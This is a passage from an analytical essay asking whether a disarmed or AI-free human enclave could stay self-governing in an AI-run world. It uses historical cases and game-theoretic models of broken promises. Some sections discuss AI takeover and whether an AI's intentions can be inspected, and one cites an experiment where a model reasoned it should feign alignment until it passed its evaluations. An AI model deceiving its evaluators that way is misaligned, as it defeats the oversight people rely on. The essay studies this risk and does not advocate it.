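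Palau's government then tried to change the rule instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Palau Shifts Nuclear Stand* (1987) reported that about 71 percent voted that August to lift the nuclear restriction and the three-quarters requirement. Palau's courts annulled the vote in 1988. Shuster (1993), in *Micronesia in Review*, recounts that during this period someone murdered a man named Bedor Bins (in 1987), gunmen shot into the home of a former speaker of the House, and the chief justice faced physical threats.

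The United States would not separate the defence terms from the rest of the treaty. In 1992, Palau's president tried to call another referendum on the approval threshold by executive order, but the acting chief justice stopped him because only the legislature could set the procedure. The legislature eventually agreed, and that November 61.8 percent of voters chose to let a simple majority approve the compact. The nuclear rule still applies to everything else. A year later, 68 percent approved the compact, according to a United Nations review of the trusteeship. That was a smaller share than in the failed 1986 vote, but it was now enough, and the compact took effect in October 1994.

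The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory* reports that seven earlier votes missed the threshold. Supporters of the compact can say that most voters wanted it every time and that a minority had blocked them for ten years. Opponents can say that the vote was repeated after every rejection but approval was final. Both are right. An enclave whose founders wanted to entrench a rule against AI, or against accepting outside weapons, would face the same problem if its neighbour could keep asking it to change the rule.

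Palauans still elect their own government, make their own laws and belong to the United Nations, but they have much less control over defence. The United States must consult Palau before deciding that an action is incompatible with American responsibility for defence, but Palau must then refrain from it. If the United States wants land for a base, Palau may propose one alternative, but must provide the original site if the Americans reject it. An arbitration board can settle most disputes under the compact, but defence disputes go instead to a joint committee and then to the two governments. In serious cases, Palau may raise its concerns with the American defence secretary in person.

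These terms mattered little for thirty years. In the early 1990s, the United States repeatedly told the UN Trusteeship Council that it had no plans for bases in Palau. Now it is clearing land for a military radar, has reopened a wartime airfield, and plans a $500 million port for navy ships. The Straits Times' *US military build-up in Palau stirs war fears* reports that Palau will be the American military's top overseas construction site in 2027. In August 2026, 2,000 people signed a petition asking how the United States would keep them safe in a war.

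Palau's government supports the port, and Palauans can end the compact by a majority vote, although some obligations may outlast it. Leaving would be expensive, because the current agreement commits $889 million over 20 years, according to DVIDS's *USINDOPACOM Commander Visits Palau, Reaffirms Enduring Partnership*. That is about $2,600 a year for every resident.

### Hong Kong: how an exception grew

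Hong Kong had no army of its own to give up. Britain defended it until 1997, and China has done so since. Britain and China agreed the Joint Declaration in 1984 without a vote by Hong Kong's residents. In it, China promised that for 50 years the city would have "a high degree of autonomy, except in foreign and defence affairs", in the words of the UK Government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong*.

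The Basic Law, which China passed in 1990 as Hong Kong's constitution, contains a broader exception than this. Article 18 lets China apply a national law in the city if the law concerns defence, foreign affairs or "other matters outside the limits of the autonomy" of the region. Some members of the drafting committee had suggested limiting this to defence and foreign affairs. Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion. The city's government tried to do so in 2003 but gave up after huge protests.

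After a year of larger and sometimes violent protests, China's parliament bypassed Hong Kong's legislature and authorized a national security law for the city on 28 May 2020. Its Standing Committee passed the law on 30 June. The law took effect in Hong Kong the same day, according to Brand Hong Kong's *National Security Law*. It forbids secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Human Rights in China's *Too Soon to Concede the Future* notes that there was no public consultation.

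The official justification is that national security was never within the city's autonomy, so Article 18 allowed the law. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's *National Security Law* (2020) presents the law as returning the city's system to "the right track". An opinion piece in China Daily (2020) argues that security "would naturally fall" under defence and foreign affairs. Critics answer that Article 23 left Hong Kong to legislate against most of these crimes, so they must have been within its autonomy. Defenders reply that China delegated this legislation but kept its own power to legislate.

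The official argument is not an absurd reading of the text, since every national government claims responsibility for national security. But the security law's crimes cover domestic politics as well as external threats, and China's Standing Committee has the final say on what both that law and the Basic Law mean. Britain could complain that China had broken the Joint Declaration, but the declaration provides no court or arbitrator to decide the matter.

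In July 2020, Hong Kong officials barred 12 pro-democracy candidates from the next legislative election. In 2021, China cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and required candidates to pass a loyalty check. In 2024, a court jailed 45 people for subversion because they had organized or stood in an unofficial primary to choose opposition candidates. Hong Kong still has its own currency, taxes, customs and commercial law. But its voters can no longer choose a legislature that opposes the government, and *Hong Kong 2020* seems right to say that the national security law effectively ended the territory's "high degree of autonomy".

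This case is especially relevant to an enclave, whose treaty would almost certainly include a safety exception. If outsiders decided what counted as a danger, they could extend the exception from AI laboratories to schools, newspapers and elections without amending the treaty.

### The Cherokee and the Lakota: protection by the party that wanted the land

The Cherokee, whose homeland covered parts of several southeastern states, accepted American protection in treaties from 1785 onwards. When Georgia tried to impose its laws on their territory, they asked the Supreme Court to stop it. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and likened their relationship with the United States to a ward's with a guardian. He concluded that the court could not hear the case because the Cherokee were not a foreign state.

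A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the court did hear a case brought by missionaries and held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. The American government, which had promised the Cherokee protection but also wanted their land, obtained a removal treaty from a small faction of them, and in 1838 soldiers began to drive out the rest. Of about 16,000 people, several thousand died in the camps or on the way west.

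The Lakota, on the northern plains, had a stronger treaty and more military power. The Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868) reserved a large territory for them, including the Black Hills, and required three-quarters of the adult men to sign before any of it could be given up, the same fraction as in Palau's constitution. After prospectors found gold, Congress took the Black Hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men, and no court stopped it. By then, the army had confiscated guns and horses from many Lakota who lived near its posts.

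In December 1890, officials feared that a new religious movement, the Ghost Dance, would lead to an uprising. Cavalry intercepted a band of about 350 Lakota under Chief Spotted Elk and took them to a camp at Wounded Knee Creek in South Dakota. The next morning, 29 December, about 500 soldiers with four light cannon surrounded the camp and searched it for weapons. A rifle went off while soldiers struggled with its owner, and the troops opened fire. They killed between 150 and 300 people, many of them women and children. About 25 soldiers died, some probably shot by their own side.

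The Lakota had lost most of their self-government before they disarmed, so disarmament did not cause that loss. Their weapons had not protected them either, since they lost the Black Hills within a year of defeating the army at Little Bighorn. Wounded Knee shows that collecting weapons by force can be the most dangerous moment of disarmament, because frightened people face armed searchers and either side may misread a movement. Outsiders who seized chips or servers from an enclave might create a similar danger, particularly if residents believed that an attack would follow.

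The Supreme Court confirmed in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that Congress could break treaties with tribes on its own authority. In 1980, the court awarded the Lakota and related tribes more than $100 million for the Black Hills. The tribes have refused the money because they want the land. More than 570 recognized tribes now have their own governments, many with police and courts. Marshall's phrase is part of the legal basis for these governments. Tribal self-government has partly recovered, but Congress can still limit it.

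### Costa Rica and Japan: limits that a country reads for itself

José Figueres abolished Costa Rica's army on 1 December 1948, a few months after his side won a short civil war. Nobody outside the country forced him to, and the decision removed an institution that might have overthrown him. The 1949 constitution forbids a permanent army but lets the country raise forces under an agreement among American states or for national defence.

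Ten days after Costa Rica announced that it would abolish its army, Costa Rican exiles invaded from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under a new mutual defence treaty, and the organization investigated and helped to end the conflict. After a second invasion in 1955, the organization sent observers and asked its members to help, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. When Nicaraguan troops entered disputed land in 2010, Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in its favour in 2015.

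Costa Rica has held regular elections since it abolished its army, while several of its neighbours with armies have had coups or civil wars. Abolishing the army may have helped its democracy. But Costa Rica was already an independent state with allies, and none of its neighbours was overwhelmingly powerful.

American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution in 1946. Article 9 renounces war and states that land, sea and air forces "will never be maintained". The Americans soon regretted how strict the article was, and in 1950, after war began in Korea, they ordered Japan to create a police reserve of 75,000 men, which became the Self-Defense Forces in 1954. The Japanese government reasoned that a country with a right to defend itself may keep the minimum force needed to do so, and that such a force is not the "war potential" that the article forbids.

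That minimum has grown. In 2014, the cabinet decided that Japan could also help an ally under attack if Japan's own survival was at stake. Japan now has one of the most capable militaries in the world, though its constitutional text has not changed since 1947. The courts have largely left the question to politicians, and the United States, which wrote the limit, has mostly encouraged Japan to relax it.

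In both Japan and Hong Kong, whoever had the power to interpret a few words greatly stretched their meaning over time to suit themselves. Japan interpreted the limits on its own arms, whereas Beijing had the final say over Hong Kong's autonomy. If an enclave could interpret its own ban on advanced AI, the AI-run world would have to worry that the "minimum" AI allowed for defence would grow every decade.

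### Which conditions went with surviving autonomy

| Case | What it gave up | By choice? | Who guaranteed its position | Who could interpret the limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland | Garrisons, fortifications and use in war | No | Ten states, with a separate Russian agreement | The signatories; no single one could change it | Autonomy intact |
| Palau | Control of defence | By vote, under pressure | The United States | The United States on defence; Palau's courts on its constitution | Self-government at home intact; American military presence growing |
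| Hong Kong | Defence and foreign affairs | No | China, with Britain as the other signatory | China's Standing Committee | Political autonomy largely lost |
| Cherokee | Independent foreign relations | By treaty, under pressure | The United States | American courts, Congress and president | Expulsion from 1838; partial recovery later |
| Lakota | Land, then remaining weapons | No | The United States | Congress and the army | Massacre in 1890; partial recovery later |
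| Costa Rica | A permanent army | Yes | Members of the Organization of American States | Costa Rica | Self-government intact |
| Japan | Armed forces, on paper | Under occupation | The United States | Japan's cabinet | Self-government intact; the limit shrank |

Communities that consented did not consistently fare better than those that did not. Ålanders never agreed to demilitarization and have done well under it, while the Cherokee signed treaties and lost their homeland. Consent alone did not protect anyone, though it may still matter morally.

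Having several guarantors looks more useful. Åland and Costa Rica both had several. The communities that fared worst depended on a single protector that could gain by breaking its word, which economists call a commitment problem. The number of guarantors probably matters less than the rivalry between them. Åland's guarantors cared about the islands because each feared that another would use them, and Britain and France let Russia fortify the islands when it was their ally. An enclave would therefore gain little from a guarantee by a dozen AI systems with the same interests.

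A narrow written limit also seems to help. It is much easier to check whether Finland has exceeded the limit of 6,000 tons of warships than to prove that something is not a threat to national security. For AI, however, a fixed number would soon be out of date. Plain wording is also not enough on its own, as Article 9 shows. Palau's broad defence clause has done little harm to its domestic politics so far, perhaps because the United States can get what it wants there without interfering in them.

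The cases give moderate support to having an outside forum for disputes. Costa Rica used one three times. Hong Kong had none, and the only court open to the Cherokee belonged to the United States, the other party to the dispute. But Åland's autonomy outlived the League of Nations by 80 years, and Palau's best protection was its own supreme court. Perhaps a local veto protected both. Finland can't change Åland's autonomy without the consent of Åland's parliament, and the United States had to wait for Palau's voters to agree. The Lakota also had a veto on paper, but the United States ignored it, so a veto works only if the stronger side chooses to respect it.

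A disarmed territory's safety seems to depend on whether its protector wants something that it can get only by taking over. Costa Rica fits the simpler idea that a territory is safest if nobody wants it, and gold certainly made things worse for the Cherokee and the Lakota. But Åland's value helped it, because several powers preferred a demilitarised Åland to one that a rival held. In *The Demilitarisation and Neutralisation of Åland*, Haavisto (2022), then Finland's foreign minister, quotes an old saying that the islands in foreign hands are "like a pistol aimed at the heart of Sweden". AIs running the world might want an enclave's land or energy, or might want to remove the last place that they could not monitor.

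An enclave could also ask for a rule like Åland's, which bars Finland's own army from stationing troops there in peacetime. By contrast, China keeps a garrison in Hong Kong, and the United States may build bases in Palau. If an enclave gave up weapons, the AI-run world could agree to keep its own weapons and armed machines out of the enclave and some distance from its border. This would make an invasion easier to see coming, though it would not prevent one.

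### Why these cases prove little

Seven cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered, especially as several tend to occur together. They are also hand-picked, and other choices would look worse. The Free City of Danzig, now Gdańsk in Poland, had almost everything that the comparison recommends: a written constitution, a ban on military bases and fortifications, a guarantee from the League of Nations and a resident League official to settle disputes. Local Nazis won its election in 1933, and Germany annexed it in 1939.

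The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had banned killing for centuries. In 1835, about 900 Māori arrived with guns. A Moriori council debated whether to fight and decided to keep the ban, and the newcomers killed or enslaved them. Communities destroyed in this way leave fewer records than those that survive, so any list of famous disarmed societies will probably make disarmament look safer than it is.

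The gap in power is another reason for caution. Nicaragua was not much stronger than Costa Rica. The United States, with about 20,000 times as many people as Palau, seems a closer match for an AI-run world dealing with an enclave, but it had rivals, allies and voters who might object to an open breach. American governments wanted the United Nations to approve the end of the trusteeship, and Soviet diplomats there readily pointed out that the compact conflicted with Palau's constitution. An AI-run world might have no rivals, allies or voters to object, and then even the record of Åland or Palau would be little guide to how it would treat an enclave.

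## Whether a promise of protection holds once the enclave cannot resist

An enclave that gives up AI or weapons has to rely on its neighbours' promise to leave it alone. The neighbours may make that promise sincerely, but they could gain more by breaking it once the enclave has disarmed.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make it comply. This can happen even if neither side hides anything or changes its aims. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several versions of the problem to a large and rapid shift in power. An enclave that disarms causes such a shift itself.

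### A promise that stops enforcing itself

Suppose that an enclave's territory is worth 100 and that a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. An armed enclave with a 0.3 chance of winning can expect 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting. The outsiders can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. Any peaceful division that gives the enclave between 20 and 40 is therefore at least as good as war for both. Suppose they agree to give the enclave 30, and the enclave then disarms, which cuts its chance of winning to 0.01.

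| | Enclave's chance of winning | Enclave expects from war | Outsiders expect from war | Enclave's possible share in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 0.3 | 20 | 60 | 20 to 40 |
| Disarmed | 0.01 | −9 | 89 | 0 to 11 |

The outsiders have 70 if they keep their promise and can expect 89 if they break it and attack, a gain of 19. They may not have to fight, because resistance would leave the enclave with −9 and it would do better to hand over almost everything.

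An enclave that foresees this will refuse to disarm. If the outsiders insist, it will prefer a war worth 20 to a peace worth at most 11, and both sides will lose a deal they would have liked.

By the same arithmetic, the outsiders have no reason to break a promise of 30 while the enclave's chance of winning is at least 0.2, because war would then bring them no more than 70. The enclave could therefore give up a third of its original chance and still be safe. A fully disarmed enclave would be safe if the outsiders would lose another 19 by breaking the promise, for example through lost trade or a fight with the enclave's allies.

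Disarming in stages might not help. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. An enclave that handed over its weapons a few at a time could face the same series of demands, unless it knew where to stop.

The example assumes that the outsiders want the territory and do not care how they get it. AI systems that valued the residents' welfare or keeping their word would count a broken promise as a loss. If they cared enough about either, there would be no commitment problem, but the enclave would need some way to know that they did.

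### Useful arms and useless arms

If the AI-run world is so strong that an enclave's own AI would not change the odds, the enclave's chance of winning is 0.01 with or without the ban. The enclave may lose medicine or independence because of the ban, but it is no less secure. If the AI could have raised that chance to 0.3, the ban lowers the most the enclave can hope to keep from 40 to 11. The AI-run world also has the most reason to want the ban in this second case, so outsiders who fear the enclave's power cannot honestly tell it that it would give up nothing important to its defence.

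An exception would be an AI that is dangerous only through accidents, because banning it would protect outsiders without weakening the enclave's defences. Such a ban is probably the easiest kind to justify. However, a system that could release a pathogen by accident could probably also help someone threaten to release one, so the risk of accidents may be hard to separate from the risk of deliberate threats.

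AI could also be useful for defence without giving the enclave a real hope of victory. If it could sabotage enough of an invader's machines to raise the outsiders' losses from a war from 10 to 29, a promise of 30 would hold even though the enclave would still almost certainly lose. Fearon points out that small nations, such as Finland and the Chechens, sometimes fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate. So an enclave should not agree that its AI is useless merely because the enclave could never win.

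### Ukraine after 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, along with 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen bombers. This was the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last of them left in 1996. In return, Ukraine received financial help and fuel for its power reactors.

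Ukraine also received the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and borders. They promised not to use force or economic pressure against it, to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine. The American negotiators deliberately offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees", the word they used for commitments to military allies.

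Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed a war in eastern Ukraine. When Ukraine asked for consultations, Russia did not attend. Russian officials argued that the memorandum only forbade nuclear attack, and President Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. The first argument rests on only a small part of the text, and the second would free any signatory from its promises whenever its neighbour changed governments. In February 2022, Russia invaded on a much larger scale, and it could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons but no combat troops, which was consistent with what they had signed.

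People still disagree about whether Ukraine could have used the nuclear weapons it gave up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, Ukraine had no plant for making or replacing warheads, and Soviet engineers had designed the missiles to reach North America, which made them poorly suited to deterring a neighbour. But Ukrainian troops guarded the weapons, and Ukrainian factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. Some analysts think Ukraine could have taken control within a year or two. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Opponents answered that Ukraine would lose Western support while its economy was collapsing, and that Russia might attack before the weapons were ready.

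How much Ukraine lost by signing the Budapest Memorandum depends on whether it could ever have used the nuclear weapons it gave up. If it could have, the memorandum was a very bad deal, but otherwise Ukraine received compensation for weapons that would not have stopped the invasions. The truth is probably in between, because weapons that were useless in 1994 might have become useful by 1996. An enclave with chips and engineers but no advanced AI would be in a similar position, and would find it just as hard to judge how much it was giving up by signing.

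Ukraine did keep a conventional army, which stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv in 2022 and gave other countries time to send much more help. An enclave under a strict arms ban would not have that time. A good record can also prove little, since Russia waited almost twenty years after signing the memorandum before it seized any territory.

### Libya after 2003

In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its chemical weapons and nuclear weapons programme. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design on the black market but was still years from a bomb. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Neither Britain nor the United States signed a treaty to protect Gaddafi's rule.

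In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces moved against an uprising in Libya. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign that included British and American aircraft helped the rebels overthrow him. Rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

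Defenders of the campaign answer that nobody had promised to let Gaddafi attack his own people. Critics say NATO was authorised to protect civilians but used that authority to change the government. Both points have some force. Most people would want outsiders to intervene if an enclave's leaders began to massacre its residents, so a promise to leave the enclave alone could hardly be unconditional. But an exception for massacres would give a neighbour who wanted the territory an excuse to take it.

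A nuclear bomb might well have kept NATO out of Libya, but it is much less clear that the programme Gaddafi gave up would have produced one by 2011. Libya still had about ten tonnes of mustard agent that year, but it had destroyed the bombs meant to carry it, and the stock did not deter NATO. Libya is therefore weaker evidence against disarming than North Korea claimed, although other governments may reasonably have concluded that good relations with a stronger power can end quickly.

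### Guarantors and reputation

In the worked example, a guarantor would have to add at least 19 to the attacker's expected losses. One that could inflict losses of 40, but had only an even chance of acting, would add 20, which is just enough. But the guarantor has its own commitment problem, because once an attack has begun, helping requires large sacrifices and the territory may already be lost. Ukraine's case was worse because one of the three countries that gave it assurances was also the most likely to attack it.

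Guarantors with competing interests are more promising, as Åland's history suggests, but an AI-run world might not have any. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think it plausible that the first AI of roughly human level would discourage investment in other AIs. They add that many copies of one system would act as a single decision-maker if the copies shared goals and could coordinate.

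Reputation might protect enclaves better if there were many of them. Suppose breaking a promise to one enclave led 50 others to withhold cooperation worth 0.4 each. The total loss would be 20, again just enough. But the others would need something to withhold, and they would have to see the broken promise as a warning about their own treatment. Fearon notes that a reputation can make a state's announcements believable only if the state deals with others often enough in similar enough situations. An AI-run world could claim the enclave it attacked was a special case, perhaps because the enclave had secretly broken the ban. The United States broke its treaty with the Lakota and still found other countries willing to sign treaties with it.

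### Whether trade can take the place of arms

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, ask how humans could avoid a war with AI systems that have different goals. They start with humans owning and controlling the AIs. Although they were not writing about enclaves, their argument can also apply to one, with the AI-run world as the stronger side.

The model has two players, humans and AIs. If they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have been better off ignoring each other.

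Salib and Goldstein doubt that the stronger side could solve this by promising basic protections, such as a right not to be destroyed. Granting protections leaves the stronger side worse off, so the weaker side will expect it to withdraw them later. Whether protections work also depends on the exact payoffs. The weaker side obeys only if it gets more than 1,000, and the stronger side prefers this arrangement to leaving the other alone only if it keeps more than 3,000. There is enough for both if an unanswered attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. A contract not to attack would be no better, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

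They propose trade instead. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, the two sides could make many small exchanges that ordinary courts could enforce. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

That total gives a distant exchange the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but this holds only for a very patient trader. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, each side would have to value next year's trade at 80 percent or more of this year's. With one a month, they would have to value it at over 99 percent. A small enclave that wanted little to do with AI might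 trade too rarely for this to work.

A small enclave would also have less to seize, so the value of trade has to be compared with what the outsiders could take. In the territory example, they gain 19 by breaking their promise. Suppose trade is worth 1 a year to them. If they valued each year's trade at 95 percent of the previous year's, it would be worth 20 in total, just enough to protect the enclave. At 90 percent, it would be worth only 10, and they would attack.

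Salib and Goldstein's model also has another danger that trade doesn't remove, which is that each side should still attack if it expects the other to, even when peace is best for both. Disarming would at least keep an enclave from frightening anyone into attacking first, which is a real advantage.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. In one review, about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But they also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, even though this damaged the country's trade. The merchants had no enforceable rights against the Inquisition, and their usefulness did not protect them.

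### Protection from a superintelligence that wants human output

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, starts from harsher assumptions. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something humans produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. He asks when it would refrain from taking everything, and considers four cases in which the humans' position gets progressively weaker.

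| Humans' position | What a patient superintelligence does | Is the enclave left alone? |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft at a cost below the harm it does | Trades at the market price | Yes |
| They cannot punish it but can move to a rival's territory | Takes a limited share | No |
| They can neither punish it nor leave | Taxes them | No |
| It has only one chance to take their output | Pays in advance for goods they have not yet made | Largely |

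Its restraint when humans cannot punish it but continue to produce depends on a simple comparison. Suppose that taking everything brings in S this year but only s in each later year, because people flee or stop producing. Taking a limited share brings in T every year. If the superintelligence values each year at δ times the one before, it will hold back when:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such conditions easily, because it has no natural lifespan and would care a good deal about the future. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and it is also impatient.

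This is a useful answer to the claim that a stronger AI with different goals would certainly destroy everyone, but it offers much less support for a promise of self-government. A disarmed enclave cannot punish its neighbour, and moving might save its people but would lose the territory. The remaining restraint is the neighbour's patience, which in Thompson's model leads it to tax the enclave and give nothing in return. He accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, where a patient owner provides food, health care and education because healthy and educated slaves produce more.

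Thompson's last case is more encouraging. The humans make only enough for themselves, so they have little to steal. If the superintelligence wants more and is patient enough, it has to pay them before they will produce more. Otherwise it ignores them, because robbing them isn't worth the effort. Thompson considers this a poor outcome, but people who wanted simple lives without AI might consider it a success.

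### If the enclave has nothing the outsiders need

Salib and Goldstein admit that trade rights would stop protecting humans if humans had nothing to offer. They think comparative advantage could delay that point for longer than people expect. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was better than humans at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers so that it could use its own computing power for more valuable work.

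Whether the promise holds depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, because they do not need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it might do better to take the world's power supply and let humans starve. An enclave's land raises the same problem, because its people cannot live on it while the AI-run world uses it for something else.

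Comparative advantage also shows only that human labour in general would be valuable. An AI-run world might already have billions of cooperative humans. If they could maintain the servers, that world would lose little by losing the enclave's workers.

Thompson's model fails in a similar way. He assumes that seizing everything reduces what the superintelligence can get later, so that s is smaller than T. But if machines could use the territory better than its residents, s might be larger than T. With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 50, δ would have to be at least 60/50, or 1.2, but δ is always below 1, so no amount of patience would protect the residents. A patient superintelligence would have even more reason to take the land, because it would value all the years of using it.

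Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to be more careful, and that they would have more reason to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. But having more reason to pay would not give them anything the superintelligence wants. An enclave with nothing to offer would have to hope that it was not in the way, or that the AI systems cared about it for some other reason.

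### Promises that the enclave could inspect

An AI system might be able to let others examine how it makes decisions, which no human government can do. If inspectors could confirm that the systems governing the outside world would keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them, the enclave would not need arms or trade to enforce those promises.

Openness alone is not enough, because in Fearon's account the commitment problem arises even when both sides fully understand each other's motives. An inspection might accurately show that a system intends to protect the enclave only as long as this suits it, which is what the enclave fears. The inspectors would have to find a rule that the system could not change, or would not want to.

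Current methods fall far short of this. Thompson notes that designers cannot yet reliably detect when and why even simple AI systems will pursue certain goals. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have unwanted goals. During testing, the model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that such deception is possible but not that it is common. Even so, an enclave would need these methods to work on systems much more capable than its inspectors.

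Better inspection methods might solve this, but the enclave would probably need advanced AI to use them, and the ban might prevent it from having any. The enclave would also have to check that the system it had examined was the one in charge. An AI-run world could have an honest system handle the treaty while a different system controlled its forces, or it could replace the honest system with a successor a few years later. The enclave would therefore have to repeat its inspections indefinitely, and it would need some recourse if a later inspection gave a different result.

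Thompson suggests that a superintelligence might choose to limit itself, such as through a fixed tax schedule or a hard cap on its share, because people produce more when they expect to keep what they make. Rulers have sometimes accepted limits for this reason. But a superintelligence would not have this reason to limit itself when dealing with an enclave whose output it did not want.

### When an AI programme invites an attack

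If a promise of protection is so doubtful, an enclave might decide to build advanced AI, which could provoke the attack it fears. Preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows stronger, is one of the commitment problems that Powell traces to shifts in power.

Suppose the disarmed enclave lives peacefully on a share of 5. The outsiders have 95 and would expect only 89 from war, so they leave it alone. Then they learn that the enclave has an AI programme that will raise its chance of winning a war from 0.01 to 0.3. Once the programme succeeds, the enclave will accept no less than 20, leaving the outsiders at most 80, so they would do better to attack now and expect 89. The enclave could promise not to demand more, but the outsiders would have no more reason to believe that than the enclave had to believe their promise of protection.

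A smaller programme might not provoke the outsiders. If it raised the enclave's chance to 0.2, they could still keep as much as 90 in peace, slightly more than they would expect from an immediate war. With these numbers, they would clearly gain by attacking once they expected the chance to exceed 0.21. An enclave would therefore be in most danger while building something that would make it much safer once finished.

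Governments have attacked unfinished weapons programmes for this kind of reason. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the strikes on Iran in 2025 also came before it had a bomb. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994 but held back, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. That threat helped North Korea develop nuclear weapons in relative safety, and a disarmed enclave would have no equivalent.

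Salib and Goldstein worry about the same danger between humans and AIs. They would therefore deny AIs a right to improve themselves, since a sudden gain in power could undermine the other side's promises. They would also deny AIs full privacy, since AIs could use it to hide new abilities. AIs running the world could give the same reasons for banning and inspecting an enclave's AI. The enclave might benefit, because a ban that outsiders could verify would remove one reason to attack. It would rather halt its programme than face a war that left it with −9, provided outsiders could see that it had really stopped.

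Powell adds another cause of war, the cost of guarding against a threat forever. Suppose that watching an enclave costs the outsiders 1 unit a year, that a war would cost them 10, and that they value each year at 95 percent of the one before. Watching forever would cost 20, twice as much as the war. The enclave therefore benefits from making inspection cheap, even if it resents the inspectors. But Fearon observes that states may hide their capabilities because revealing them would leave the states vulnerable. Full inspection would also show the outsiders how little the enclave could do to resist.

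## Whether self-government survives the ban

Even if the outside world never attacks, a ban might still defeat the purpose of having an enclave. The argument goes like this:

1. The enclave exists so that its members can govern their own lives.
2. In an AI-run world, advanced AI shapes the conditions of everyone's life, including life inside the enclave.
3. A community that may not have advanced AI cannot control those conditions.
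4. So the ban defeats the enclave's purpose.

The first premise fits what people usually mean by self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, people who claim that their group has a right to live autonomously are rejecting the political and legal authority of those outside it. The second premise is plausible too, since the outsiders' AI would affect the price of everything the enclave bought and whether there was a war.

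The conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because no community controls everything that affects its life. Icelanders do not set the world price of fish or oil, but they still govern themselves. The argument therefore depends on how much control self-government requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

The answer may also differ between enclaves. Suppose there are three. The abstaining enclave rejects AI on principle and would not build it if it could. The independent enclave objects only to being ruled by outside AI systems and would gladly build its own. The inherited enclave's founders rejected AI and accepted a permanent ban by treaty, but their grandchildren want to reverse that decision.

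### Being left alone

Isaiah Berlin (1959), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, defined "negative" freedom as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Inability alone, such as being unable to jump ten feet into the air, does not make a person unfree. Someone too poor to buy bread is unfree only if other people's arrangements keep him poor. By this test, an enclave loses freedom if outsiders stop its engineers from building advanced AI or forbid anyone to sell it chips, but not if it simply has too few engineers.

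Berlin's definition of freedom covers only interference by human beings. Taken literally, it would not count a ban enforced by AI systems as a loss of freedom, just as it does not count bad weather. It seems fair to extend the definition to such a ban, because a system that deliberately stops people from doing something is much more like a police force than a storm.

The independent enclave then loses an important liberty, and so does the inherited enclave once its people want AI. The abstaining enclave loses only something nobody there wants, but inspectors would intrude on it as much as on the others.

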